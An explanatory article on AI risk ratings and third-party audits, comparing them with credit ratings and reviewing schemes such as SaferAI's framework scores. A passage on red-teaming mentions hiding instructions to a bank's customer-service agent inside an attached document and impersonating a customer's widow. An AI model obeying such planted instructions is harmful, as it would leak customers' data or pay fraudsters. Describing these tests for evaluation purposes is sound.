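# AI Risk Ratings and Third-Party AI Audits

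## What AI risk ratings and audits are

An AI risk rating is a published grade or score that places an AI company, model or product on a common scale. A third-party AI audit is an examination by an outside party that ends in an opinion on whether a company meets stated criteria or whether its claims are true. Both exist because customers, insurers and governments know mostly what the developer, the company that builds an AI system, chooses to publish. The developer also knows what went into the training, which tests the system failed and who approved the release.

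Several organisations now grade AI developers and models without asking permission, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far when it says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they picked. But these organisations work largely from public documents and products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outside assessors, who may be more credible, often lack access.

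### From evidence to a decision

In every rating or audit, someone chooses what to assess, gathers evidence about it, judges the evidence and publishes a result, and someone else then acts on that result.

A bank might want an AI agent to answer its customers' messages and have three vendors to choose from. An agent is a program built around a language model that can write and also take actions, such as looking up a balance, freezing a card or refunding a fee. The bank cannot inspect how any of the three agents works, and a bad choice could lead to leaked account details or refunds paid to fraudsters. So it looks for an opinion from an outside organisation that issues ratings (a rater) or carries out audits (an auditor). The rater or auditor assesses the agent using evidence such as the vendor's written policies, the agent's answers to test messages, or records of how it behaved for other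 customers. It then publishes a grade or a report, which helps the bank decide whether to sign a contract.

The process can fail at any step. The evidence may concern a different version of the agent from the one on sale, or the published result may leave out the finding the bank most needed. The judging also matters more than readers of a single grade tend to assume. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, a 2026 project that grades models on four categories of large-scale risk, gives readers a slider that changes how much a model's capability counts alongside its measured behaviour. It reports that moving the slider can substantially change both the grades and the order of the models, even though the test results stay the same.

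### Evaluation, audit, certificate and rating

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, the bank's engineers might write 500 messages from imaginary customers and count how often one vendor's agent reveals someone else's balance. If it does so three times, the failure rate is 0.6 percent. Deciding whether that rate is acceptable is a separate step.

The bank also learns little about criminals from ordinary messages. To learn more, it needs red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts by people or software to make a system fail or cause harm. A red-teamer might pose as a customer's widow, or hide instructions to the agent inside an attached document. If each try has a 0.6 percent chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker who simply keeps trying has a better than even chance of at least one success after 116 tries. A skilled attacker,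 who learns from each refusal, should need fewer.

An audit starts from a claim or a criterion. For example, a vendor might promise in its brochure that its AI agent never refunds more than $200 without human approval and that the company deletes transcripts after thirty days. An auditor reads the settings, samples past refunds, interviews staff and gives an opinion on whether the vendor keeps these promises. Evaluations and red-teaming may supply part of the evidence. The opinion covers only the criteria audited, so if the vendor promised nothing about treating customers equally, a favorable opinion doesn't show whether it does. Brundage and colleagues warn of an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, though the auditors' job is more limited. They also want each AI audit to state its assurance level, meaning how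 much confidence its conclusion deserves given the auditor's access and checks. Sampling two hundred refunds justifies more confidence than only reading the refund policy.

A certificate is a pass against a published standard, valid for a fixed period. It saves the bank from reading an audit report and suits a purchasing department that needs a yes or a no. But if all three vendors hold one, the bank cannot tell from the certificates which agent is safest, or by how much.

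A rating lets a bank compare AI agents in seconds, since an agent with a B ranks above one with a D on the same scale. But the bank has to accept the rater's decisions about which failures count and how heavily. The grade may depend largely on offensive language when the bank cares mostly about refund errors.

Many writers use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to any measurement of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside verification of AI, rejects the word "audit" for its own proposal. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the group's essay in the Washington Examiner, describes the proposal as an independent crash test of the products, not a check on whether a company kept its word. Other writers call similar schemes audits. To interpret any of these words in a press release,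 a reader needs to know what evidence someone examined and what criterion they applied.

### Companies, models and products

The bank's vendor probably rents the language model inside its agent from a developer, then adds its own instructions, filters and connections to the bank's systems. An outside body can therefore rate the developer, the model or the finished product, and the three results can conflict.

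The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine developers letter grades in areas such as governance and safety frameworks, their published policies for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks. SaferAI, another nonprofit, scores how well developers manage risk. In a TIME article that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says such work is meant to show which companies act on what they say. That helps somebody judging the industry, but it is weaker guidance for the bank. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores do not certify how individual models perform in use.

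Model ratings come closer. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, runs newly released models through its own tests and publishes the results for each model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, grades models on how they respond to hazardous requests. But a model that resists most attacks in a laboratory can still do damage once a vendor connects it to a payment system with broad permissions, and a weaker model may be harmless if it can only give opening hours.

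AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, addresses the product the bank is buying. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on another company's frontier model (one at or near the best available) is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. They use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of treating the part that someone examined as if it were the whole.

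Ratings and audits also differ in who requests them. A rater produces an unsolicited rating without the rated party's request or payment, usually from public information. The Future of Life Institute's index is an example, although the institute also sends the companies a survey. The institute has no customer to lose by giving a low grade. In commissioned work, the company being examined invites the auditor and commonly pays, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. The auditor can then see internal records but has a reason to keep the client happy. Access and payment do not always go together. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and is funded by donations, has reviewed a developer's internal risk assessment with the developer's cooperation.

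### Who acts on the results

Buyers use ratings and audits to choose between vendors and set contract terms. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports the views of Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that develops auditing standards but does no audits itself. He thinks large buyers may come to insist on audits before they rely on a model, and insurers might require one before covering a business that depends on AI. Investors could also use audits to decide whether to fund a developer. By his reasoning, a publicly traded developer that skipped outside audits could face shareholder lawsuits if a hidden flaw later caused its share price to drop sharply.

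Regulators need to know whether a developer has met its legal duties. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rated companies also use the results. The law firm Vedder bought a score for its own handling of AI partly to show it to clients.

These decisions require different kinds of information. The bank wants a comparison, and the regulator wants a pass-or-fail threshold. An insurer would most like an estimate of how often a system will fail and how much each failure will cost, which none of the schemes in the table provides.

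| Scheme | Thing rated or examined | Main evidence | Form of the result | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index* | Developers | Public documents and a company survey, judged by seven experts | Letter grades, A to F | The institute, a nonprofit |
| SaferAI ratings | Developers' risk management | Published safety frameworks and related documents | Percentages | SaferAI, a nonprofit |
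| MLCommons AILuminate | Models | Responses to a large set of hazardous prompts | Five grades, from Poor to Excellent | MLCommons, a consortium whose members include developers |
| Gray Swan, *Frontier Hazard Tracker* | Models, including models acting as agents | Private tests and attacks collected in public red-teaming contests | Percentages for each test | Gray Swan, an AI security company |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents on sale to businesses | An auditor's review of safeguards, plus technical tests | Certificate | The company seeking the certificate |
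| METR reviews | Developers' own risk assessments | The assessment and non-public information from the developer | Written opinion, without a grade | METR, a nonprofit funded by donations |

### Proposals for an AI rating agency

No organisation yet has the standing in rating AI that Moody's or S&P has in rating debt. Moody's, founded in 1909, describes its product as independent, forward-looking opinions on credit risk. Others offer such opinions too, but most large borrowers carry the big agencies' grades, and lenders and regulators have built those grades into contracts and rules. According to an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* describes the wider practice of AI assurance as fragmented and at an early stage.

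Credit agencies also rate AI companies, and their ratings can be confused with AI risk ratings. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* cites a Financial Times report that two banks advising Anthropic and OpenAI on their stock market listings were lobbying the agencies for investment-grade ratings. A credit rating measures how likely a company is to repay its lenders, so a developer with steady sales could earn a high one even if its model readily helped criminals.

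Anyone can call their product a rating. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) ranks more than 100 agents, and the company describes it as the first independent security rating for them. The Boston Global Forum has launched an "AIWS Trust Rating", and Pulse 2.0's *AI Clear* profiles a start-up that presents itself as a rating agency for AI transparency. Since September 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, has run RiskRubric, which uses automated red-teaming and public information to give each model a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade. With so many scales in use, a B from one rater need not mean the same as a B from another.

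AIQA Global, a Chicago firm that launched its AIQ Score in April 2026, most openly imitates the credit agencies. The score runs from 0 to 200 and draws on 250 data points, fifty for each of five areas such as oversight and staff education (Shashoua, 2026, *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability*). The founders hope eventually to publish at least "shadow" ratings of every listed company from public disclosures, which would give them the breadth of a credit agency. However, the score measures how well an organisation governs its use of AI, so it would be more useful to somebody judging the bank than to the bank when it is choosing an agent to buy.

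In IR Impact's *Why companies and investors need AI performance scorings*, William Cox makes an investor's case for standard scores for AI systems and for companies' AI strategies. He compares them to bond ratings. In the panic of 1873, he writes, when investors had no ratings to consult, 36 percent of American corporate bonds defaulted and more than 100 railroad companies that had issued bonds collapsed. John Moody began grading railroad bonds in 1909, and Cox credits the grades with a later fall in defaults. Cox is a partner in a firm called All Scorings, so he has a commercial interest in the adoption of AI scores. The comparison is also limited, because investors could check Moody's grades against actual defaults, while nobody has agreed on what event would prove an AI score wrong.

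An essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, proposes a system modeled on film ratings instead. Developers would volunteer their products for outside evaluation and receive labels such as "child-safe" or "financial-advisory". A council of developers, state regulators, consumer advocates and academics would oversee the system. The labels would describe suitable uses more than degrees of risk. A "financial-advisory" label would give the bank fewer products to choose from but would not rank them.

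Legislators have taken up a different design, in which governments license private verifiers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) set out an early version and cited credit rating agencies as a warning, because courts had accepted their argument that ratings are mere opinions and the market for approved agencies was not competitive. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress as of July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed "independent verification organizations". According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), these would evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five such bodies, while a California bill to give certified developers protection from lawsuits failed. These bodies would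 resemble licensed auditors more than Moody's, because a verdict that risk is acceptable does not let buyers compare the developers that pass.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers founded in 1959, does compare products by publishing car ratings. An essay in Lawfare proposes an AI benchmarking consortium modelled on it. Weil would go further and make developers carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk also pays when its judgement is wrong. This gives the insurer a better incentive than a verifier that depends on repeat business from the developers it clears. Weil concedes that a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too, so the premium would not reflect the most extreme risks, and he wants public oversight to remain for those.

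## What a grade means, compared with credit ratings

Credit agencies can check their grades against which borrowers later default. Decades of default records show that their grades rank ordinary companies well by risk. The agencies had no comparable record for the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, and those grades were badly wrong. AI raters have no such record either, and it isn't obvious which outcomes they would count.

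### The meaning of a credit grade

S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines a credit rating as a forward-looking opinion about a borrower's capacity and willingness to pay its debts when they fall due. The grades run from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC and CC to D (default), with plus and minus signs for finer steps. Investors call grades of BBB- and above investment grade, and the rest speculative grade. S&P defines the grades in words, without probabilities. A AAA borrower has an "extremely strong" capacity to pay and a BBB borrower an "adequate" one, while a B borrower can pay for now but would probably struggle if conditions worsened. S&P also states that it does not audit the information behind a rating and accepts no duty to verify it.

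The letters are therefore a ranking. S&P Global, the agency's parent company, tells investors that ratings concern the "relative likelihood" of default. AA borrowers should default less often than BBB borrowers, whatever the actual rates turn out to be.

Moody's measures something slightly different. An older Moody's guide describes its long-term ratings as measures of expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors then lose. Moody's current explanation, *Credit ratings*, also covers the risk of a missed payment and the estimated loss. That loss can vary widely within a single default. When AxsessToday defaulted in Australia in 2018, investors in its secured bonds got all their capital back, while those in its unsecured bonds got about 34 percent (Sheridan, 2026, *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings*).

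*A Theory of Credit Rating Criteria*, by Guo, Kou and colleagues, shows that the choice of measure also affects how easily sellers of debt can improve grades without reducing risk. Suppose a $100 debt has a 2 percent chance of losing $40. The seller splits it into a senior half and a junior half, and the junior half takes any losses first. The junior half's chance of a loss is still 2 percent, so a scale based on the probability of default gives it the same grade as the original debt. The senior half is now safe and gets a better grade, though the total risk is unchanged. This is harder on an expected-loss scale, because the junior half's expected loss is 1.6 percent of its value, double the original debt's 0.8 percent, and its grade may fall. Guo and colleagues prove that when investors price debt by its grade alone, and the seller cuts it into three or more slices, the default-probability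 scale always lets the seller raise more money.

### Checking grades against defaults

S&P's yearly default study needs an exact definition of default. According to Sheridan, the study records a default when a company first misses a payment on any debt, unless there is a genuine commercial dispute or the company pays within the contract's grace period. A distressed exchange, in which a struggling company gets its lenders to accept worse terms, also counts. Applying that rule takes judgement, and it affects much of the default count. In S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), such exchanges make up 59.3 percent of the 145 defaults in 2024.

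The observed default rate is the number of rated companies that defaulted during a year, divided by the number that held a rating on January 1. S&P started 1981 with 1,349 rated companies, and two defaulted that year, a rate of 0.15 percent. Agencies count each default under the company's January 1 grade, which limits how much they can make their record look better by downgrading a company just before it fails. A downgrade before January 1 can still have that effect. The Swedish property developer Samhallsbyggnadsbolaget had an investment grade a year before it defaulted in March 2024, but it had lost that grade by January 1, so it counts as a speculative-grade default.

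The table gives the study's one-year rates. The five-year column comes from the same study, as reproduced in *Moody’s Investment Grade Ratings*, a page by the property brokerage InvestmentGrade.com.

| Grade | Average one-year default rate, 1981–2024 | Lowest and highest year | Default rate over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% | 0.34% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% to 0.38% | 0.28% |
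| A | 0.05% | 0.00% to 0.38% | 0.39% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% to 0.99% | 1.36% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0.00% to 4.24% | 5.75% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% to 13.84% | 15.60% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 0.00% to 49.46% | 46.53% |

On average, companies with lower credit ratings default more often, and the differences are large. Companies in the bottom group default within a year almost 190 times as often as BBB companies. But a rating doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of default. Among B companies, 0.25 percent defaulted in 2007 and 10.87 percent in 2009. The order is also less reliable at the top, where AAA companies have defaulted slightly more often over five years than AA companies, presumably because so few of either default.

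A newer edition covers 2025, when defaults fell by 19 percent, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*. Sheridan quotes its five-year rates as 0.41 percent for A- and 2.31 percent for BBB-. The 2019 figures were 0.68 and 3.44 percent, so even the long-run averages change.

S&P measures how well its grades rank companies with the Gini ratio, also called the accuracy ratio. It is 0 if the grades sort companies no better than chance and 1 if all the defaults fall among the lowest-ranked companies. For example, if an agency rates 100 companies and ten default, a ratio of 1 means those ten were ranked lowest.

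| Grade | Companies | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 7 |
| Middle | 30 | 2 |
| High | 50 | 1 |

The calculation starts with the low grade, which holds 20 percent of the companies and 70 percent of the defaults. Adding the middle grade brings the totals to 50 percent of the companies and 90 percent of the defaults. Plotted, these totals form a curve above the diagonal that random grades would produce. The area between the curve and the diagonal is 0.285. If the agency had ranked the ten defaulters below everyone else, the area would have been 0.45. The Gini ratio is 0.285 / 0.45, or about 0.63.

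An equivalent method without a graph is to compare each of the ten defaulters with each of the 90 survivors, which makes 900 pairs. The defaulter has the lower grade in 637 pairs and the higher grade in 67, and the rest are ties. The difference, 570, divided by 900 is again 0.63.

S&P's corporate ratings scored 89.4 percent on this measure in 2024. The long-run average is 82.9 percent for one-year periods and 71.7 percent for five-year periods. These are good results, but they show only how well the grades put companies in order of risk. If twice as many companies had defaulted in every grade of the example, the Gini ratio would have improved from 0.63 to 0.71, even though investors would have lost twice as much.

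By contrast, the law professor Frank Partnoy argues in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017) that ratings carry little or no information and are valuable mainly because regulations require them. The default tables are hard to reconcile with the claim that ratings carry no information, at least for companies. But the tables compare the grades with chance, and a Gini ratio doesn't measure how much a grade adds to what an investor already learns from bond prices and company accounts.

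### The failure of mortgage ratings

A mortgage-backed security passes homeowners' loan payments on to investors. Banks cut each one into slices called tranches. Investors in the top slice received their money first, and those in the bottom slices took the first losses. The lower slices were hard to sell. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report, banks pooled BBB slices from many mortgage securities into a new security, a collateralised debt obligation or CDO, and cut that into slices as well. The rating agencies then graded most of the new security AAA.

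This made sense only if the BBB slices would fail at different times. The agencies believed that if one security went bad, another had only a very small chance of going bad with it. Suppose a pool holds 100 securities, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. If all 100 depend on the same housing market and fail together, the chance is one in 20. Each security has a 5 percent chance of failing in both cases, so even perfect data on how often individual securities fail would not show whether they fail together.

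The rating agencies had little data on how the newer, riskier mortgages performed, or on how mortgages in general performed when house prices stagnated or fell. When prices did fall, borrowers in many regions defaulted at once. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of the downgraded securities kept paying, but AAA is supposed to be the grade that needs the least correction. Over a longer period, according to S&P Global's own figures, AAA structured securities, which include mortgage securities, had a five-year default rate of 3.49 percent, about ten times the rate for AAA companies.

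Getting ratings from more than one agency gave little protection. *Credit Rating Crisis 2009* reports that more than 80 percent of the slices it studied had ratings from two or three agencies. It says one of the main causes of the disaster was reliance on statistical models that ignored economy-wide links between defaults, though it calls its evidence for this anecdotal. Partnoy had criticised the models on similar grounds before the crisis. Conflicts of interest also played a part, since the sellers of the securities paid for the grades and could shop around for good ones, but an agency without any conflict would still have lacked the same data.

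The stability of a rating is also weak evidence that it is right. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs, told the Commission that the stability of the ratings had "lulled" him and other investors. Agencies still report stability as a sign of quality. KBRA (2026), a smaller agency, notes that more than 99.3 percent of its AAA securities kept that grade over one year. That is reassuring if the original grades were right, but wrong grades also stay the same when an agency is slow to notice its mistakes.

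American insurance regulators no longer rely on agency ratings for residential and commercial mortgage securities and model their value instead, according to *Rating Agencies* (2024) from the NAIC, the regulators' national association. They still use ratings for other assets but are reviewing whether to continue.

### An AI equivalent of default

To check an AI rating in the same way, a rater needs an event it can count. Different people should agree on whether the event has happened, it must happen often enough to produce a rate, and it must be attributable to a specific rated company or product.

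A serious incident is the most natural choice, because readers want the grade to predict harm. For the bank that wants an AI agent to answer its customers, an incident might mean that the agent reveals one customer's balance to another or pays out more than $1,000 that the bank didn't owe. Definitions like these work well for one kind of product but are harder to extend across products, since somebody would have to decide how much bad medical advice is as serious as a $1,000 refund. The rater would also have to choose, as credit agencies do, between weighing losses and simply counting events, which would treat a leaked balance and an emptied account as equal.

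Finding the incidents is difficult too. A lender notices when a payment doesn't arrive, but a bank customer may never learn that someone else saw her balance, and the bank has reasons to keep quiet. A rate also needs a denominator. S&P knows how many companies it rated on January 1, but a list of AI incidents collected from the news doesn't count the systems that ran all year without trouble or show how much work each system did. An agent that answers a million customers has more chances to fail than one that answers a hundred.

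A bad refund might stem from the language model, the vendor's filters, the permissions the bank granted or an unusually clever thief. Credit agencies mostly avoid having to assign blame, because a company that misses a payment has defaulted whether the cause was fraud, a recession or bad luck. A product rating could likewise count every incident against the product. Counting them all against the developer of the underlying model would be less fair, because vendors put the same model into products with very different safeguards.

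Defeated safeguards are much easier to count. A red-teamer tries to make the agent reveal a balance, and it either does or doesn't. The rater can repeat the attack thousands of times and knows exactly which version of the agent failed. The trouble is that the result depends on the attacker's skill and persistence, and that a successful attack in a test harms nobody. It resembles a company's heavy debt load more than a missed payment: it is a reason to expect trouble, and someone still has to show how often trouble follows. There is also a risk of circularity. If a rater grades models by their resistance to attacks and then checks the grades with more attacks, it learns whether its tests agree with each other. It doesn't learn whether the lower-graded models cause more harm. (Raters of companies' cyber-security have an outside event to check against, in the form of data breaches.)

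A developer's breach of its own policy is closest in form to a default, because a debt is also a promise. S&P's definition of a D rating includes the "breach of an imputed promise". A breach is clearly the developer's failure, and if the developer promised to finish certain tests before release, it is also clear what would count as a breach. But developers write their own policies, and a vague policy is hard to break, so a count of breaches would favour the companies that promised least. Outsiders also may not hear about a breach, and with only a handful of frontier developers, there would be few breaches to count.

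S&P's treatment of distressed exchanges suggests a partial remedy. If a struggling company persuades its lenders to accept less than it originally promised, S&P counts that as a default. An AI rater could likewise count it as a breach when a developer weakens a commitment it was about to break. That would take judgement, but so does S&P's rule, which now accounts for most defaults.

Serious incidents, defined narrowly for one type of product, look like the best of these options for a buyer such as the bank, but counting them depends on customers or vendors reporting failures they would rather hide. Breaches of policy suit ratings of developers better, though they measure reliability more than harm. Neither is much use for the most extreme risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, because a rater can't compile a default table from events that everyone is trying to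 prevent from ever happening.

### How many systems a rater must watch

Suppose that raters, vendors and banks agree on what counts as a serious incident and report every one honestly. A rater gives some agents an A and others a B. In truth, 1 percent of the A agents and 2 percent of the B agents have a serious incident each year. How many agents must the rater follow to show that the two grades have different incident rates?

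The answer depends on how sure it wants to be. By convention, researchers often accept a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). A standard formula then gives the number of systems needed in each grade:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the bracket comes to 0.0295 and the squared difference to 0.0001, so n, the number of system-years the rater needs in each grade, is about 2,300. A system-year is one system in use for one year. The rater would then expect about 23 incidents among the A agents and 46 among the B agents.

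| Yearly incident rates to tell apart | System-years needed in each grade |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | About 235,000 |

Telling two grades apart takes far more data when incidents are rarer, even if one grade is always twice as risky as the other. This is why credit agencies also have trouble distinguishing grades at the safe end of their scales. By the same formula, separating S&P's average one-year default rates for AA and A companies would take roughly 60,000 company-years in each grade. S&P has been collecting default data since 1981 and had about 6,800 rated companies at the start of 2024.

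AI raters have far less data than that. Adversa AI's ranking covers somewhat more than 100 agents, so each year the whole list provides about one twentieth of the data needed for a single grade. The Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, so it would need more than 250 years to collect 2,300 developer-years of data.

Waiting that long wouldn't help, because the systems change within months. Within a year, a vendor may replace the language model inside its agent, rewrite the agent's instructions and connect it to a new payment system. Companies change too, but usually more slowly, and the debt being rated stays the same. If a rater counts each new version as a new system, it may get only half a system-year of data from each customer before the next version arrives. If it pools the versions, most of the record may describe software that is no longer sold. Attackers also learn new methods,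 so even an unchanged agent can become riskier.

### Products that fail together

A rater who counted 2,300 banks using the same agent for a year as 2,300 system-years would overstate the amount of data. The formula assumes that failures are independent, as the agencies did with mortgages, but banks that use the same agent share its weaknesses. A trick that works on one bank's agent may work on all of them within a day. Agents from competing vendors can also share weaknesses if they are built on the same model.

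Even a weak link between failures greatly increases the amount of data a rater needs. Suppose that each bank has a 1 percent chance of an incident in a year, but that the chance rises to about 6 percent once another bank using the same model has had one (a correlation of 0.05). If the banks come in groups of 100, each group on a different model, the rater needs data from about 13,800 banks per grade to learn as much as it would from 2,300 independent ones. If all the banks use one model, no number of them can provide more information than 20 independent banks would. A rater therefore learns more by following banks that use many different models.

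Correlation between failures also matters for the bank's insurer, even if the grade is accurate. With 100 insured banks and a 1 percent annual incident rate, the insurer expects one claim a year. If failures are independent, it will rarely see more than three or four in a year. If they all come from one shared flaw, it may see none for decades and then 100 at once. The insurer can't tell which case it faces from product grades alone, so the rater would also need to publish which model each product uses.

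### What AI grades mean now, and why they can still help

Current AI grades describe either practices, as the Future of Life Institute's letter grades do, or test results, as AILuminate's grades do. Both are probably related to harm, but no rater has shown, with a track record like S&P's, that lower-graded systems go on to cause more harm, and none can give a tested probability of harm for any grade.

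An ordinal grade, which gives only an order, can still be useful. The bank choosing one of three vendors doesn't need to know whether the best agent has a 1 percent or a 3 percent chance of a serious incident. Even a ranking with a Gini ratio of only 0.3 would favour the right product in about 65 percent of comparisons between one that will fail and one that won't, counting ties as half. But nobody knows whether the ratio for a given AI rating is 0.3, zero or below zero. It could be below zero if, for instance, the vendors with the best paperwork also gave their agents the most power over customers' money.

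Credit ratings were in a similar position at first. The early academic studies that Partnoy cites date from 1938 and 1958, decades after John Moody's first grades. Investors used the grades in the meantime, and presumably many benefited. They were also comparing companies that owed the same kind of debt, which made a bad ranking easier to notice.

Some bad grades are useful even without a table of default rates. If an agent reveals account balances in response to simple requests, a bank can reject it without knowing how often criminals will make such requests. A good grade is harder to interpret because the agent may be safe, or the rater may not have tested for what will go wrong. A ranking of three agents also doesn't show whether the best one is good enough to use.

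A rater that wanted evidence for its grades could start with fewer of them. Distinguishing a 1 percent incident rate from a 10 percent rate takes only about 100 system-years in each grade, although the formula is rough when the safer group is expected to have only one incident. Two wide grades for one kind of product, such as customer-service agents at banks, might therefore be testable within a few years, while seven fine grades covering every sort of AI system would not be. The test would require the agents to run on enough different models and the banks to report their incidents.

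## Scores from published documents

The easiest way to rate an AI developer is to read what it publishes. A rater needs no permission to do this and can ask the same questions about every company, but has to rely on evidence the developer wrote.

### How a sentence becomes a score

SaferAI's ratings are the easiest to examine because the nonprofit publishes its reasons for every score. The study behind them, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers.

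In 2024 SaferAI read everything the companies made public, including research papers and model cards (the reports that developers release with a model to describe its abilities and test results). This time the researchers read only the companies' frameworks. They argue that a framework is a standing commitment, while a paper may describe something a company did once. Large companies also publish more, which would have given them an advantage. The drawback is that Anthropic, which described in 2022 how it used red-teaming to look for unknown dangers, earns no credit for this unless its current framework commits it to the practice.

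Raters score companies on a set of indicators. SaferAI's study has 65, which it calls criteria. They come from a 2025 proposal that borrows from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking. Three of the proposal's six authors also worked on the ratings, so SaferAI is largely measuring companies against its own idea of good practice. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (for example, with security measures and safeguards) and governing the whole process. Each criterion has a checklist. One checklist includes whether the company states its risk tolerance, the most harm it is willing to accept, for every type of risk it covers. Either a number of deaths or a description of a scenario is enough.

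The researchers then searched each framework for passages relevant to each criterion. For risk tolerance, they found that Meta lists the "catastrophic outcomes" it must try to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Elon Musk's company xAI gives a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm".

To turn such passages into numbers, the researchers used a scale with seven steps:

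| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject |
| 10% | A bare mention |
| 25% | Some information, but sparse |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the researchers thought that distinguishing no mention from a bare mention required more precision than distinguishing between middling answers. Meta got 75 percent for its risk tolerance. xAI got 50 percent because its figures, though exact, cover misuse of its models but not the loss of human control over them. Google DeepMind got 10 percent because it never defines "heightened" or "severe".

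A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may", because a framework is supposed to settle in advance what a company will do. In February 2025, for example, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version of its framework says only that it "may" show such teams unredacted copies of its publications, and its scores for outside checking fell. On some criteria, a company can make up for a weak promise by letting third-party auditors check what it does.

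One researcher made the first scores for three of the four groups, and a second did so for governance. In the last step, two more researchers reviewed all 780 scores (one per company per criterion) for consistency. This is a weaker check than having two people score the same framework separately, since a reviewer who starts from a colleague's score may be drawn towards it. Publication is probably the better safeguard, because the researchers released more than 100,000 words of quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements that Meta or anyone else can use to dispute a particular score.

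Some of those disputes would have no right answer, because the line between "sparse" information and "a structured approach with important gaps" is partly a matter of opinion. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one from 25 to 50 percent would add about 0.4 points to a company's overall score, so three such changes would erase a one-point lead.

### SaferAI's results

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
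|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
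| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median score is 18 percent, measured against a standard that no AI company yet meets. Stelling and colleagues chose that standard because regulators and investors may expect from AI the kind of assurance that they get from older dangerous industries.

It may be fairer to compare a company with what other AI companies already promise. The researchers took the best score any company got on each criterion and combined these into a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent. (The study's summary gives 51, apparently because it uses a lower figure for one of the four groups.) A company that copied the best passages from its competitors' frameworks would score three times the current median. The ceiling can be far above every actual score. If one company gets 75 and 10 on two equally weighted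 criteria, and another gets 10 and 75, both average 42.5 while the ceiling is 75. The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because picking the best of twelve scores tends to select ones where the researchers were too generous.

Most or all of the twelve companies share some gaps. Nine scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored 10 percent at most. Seven scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

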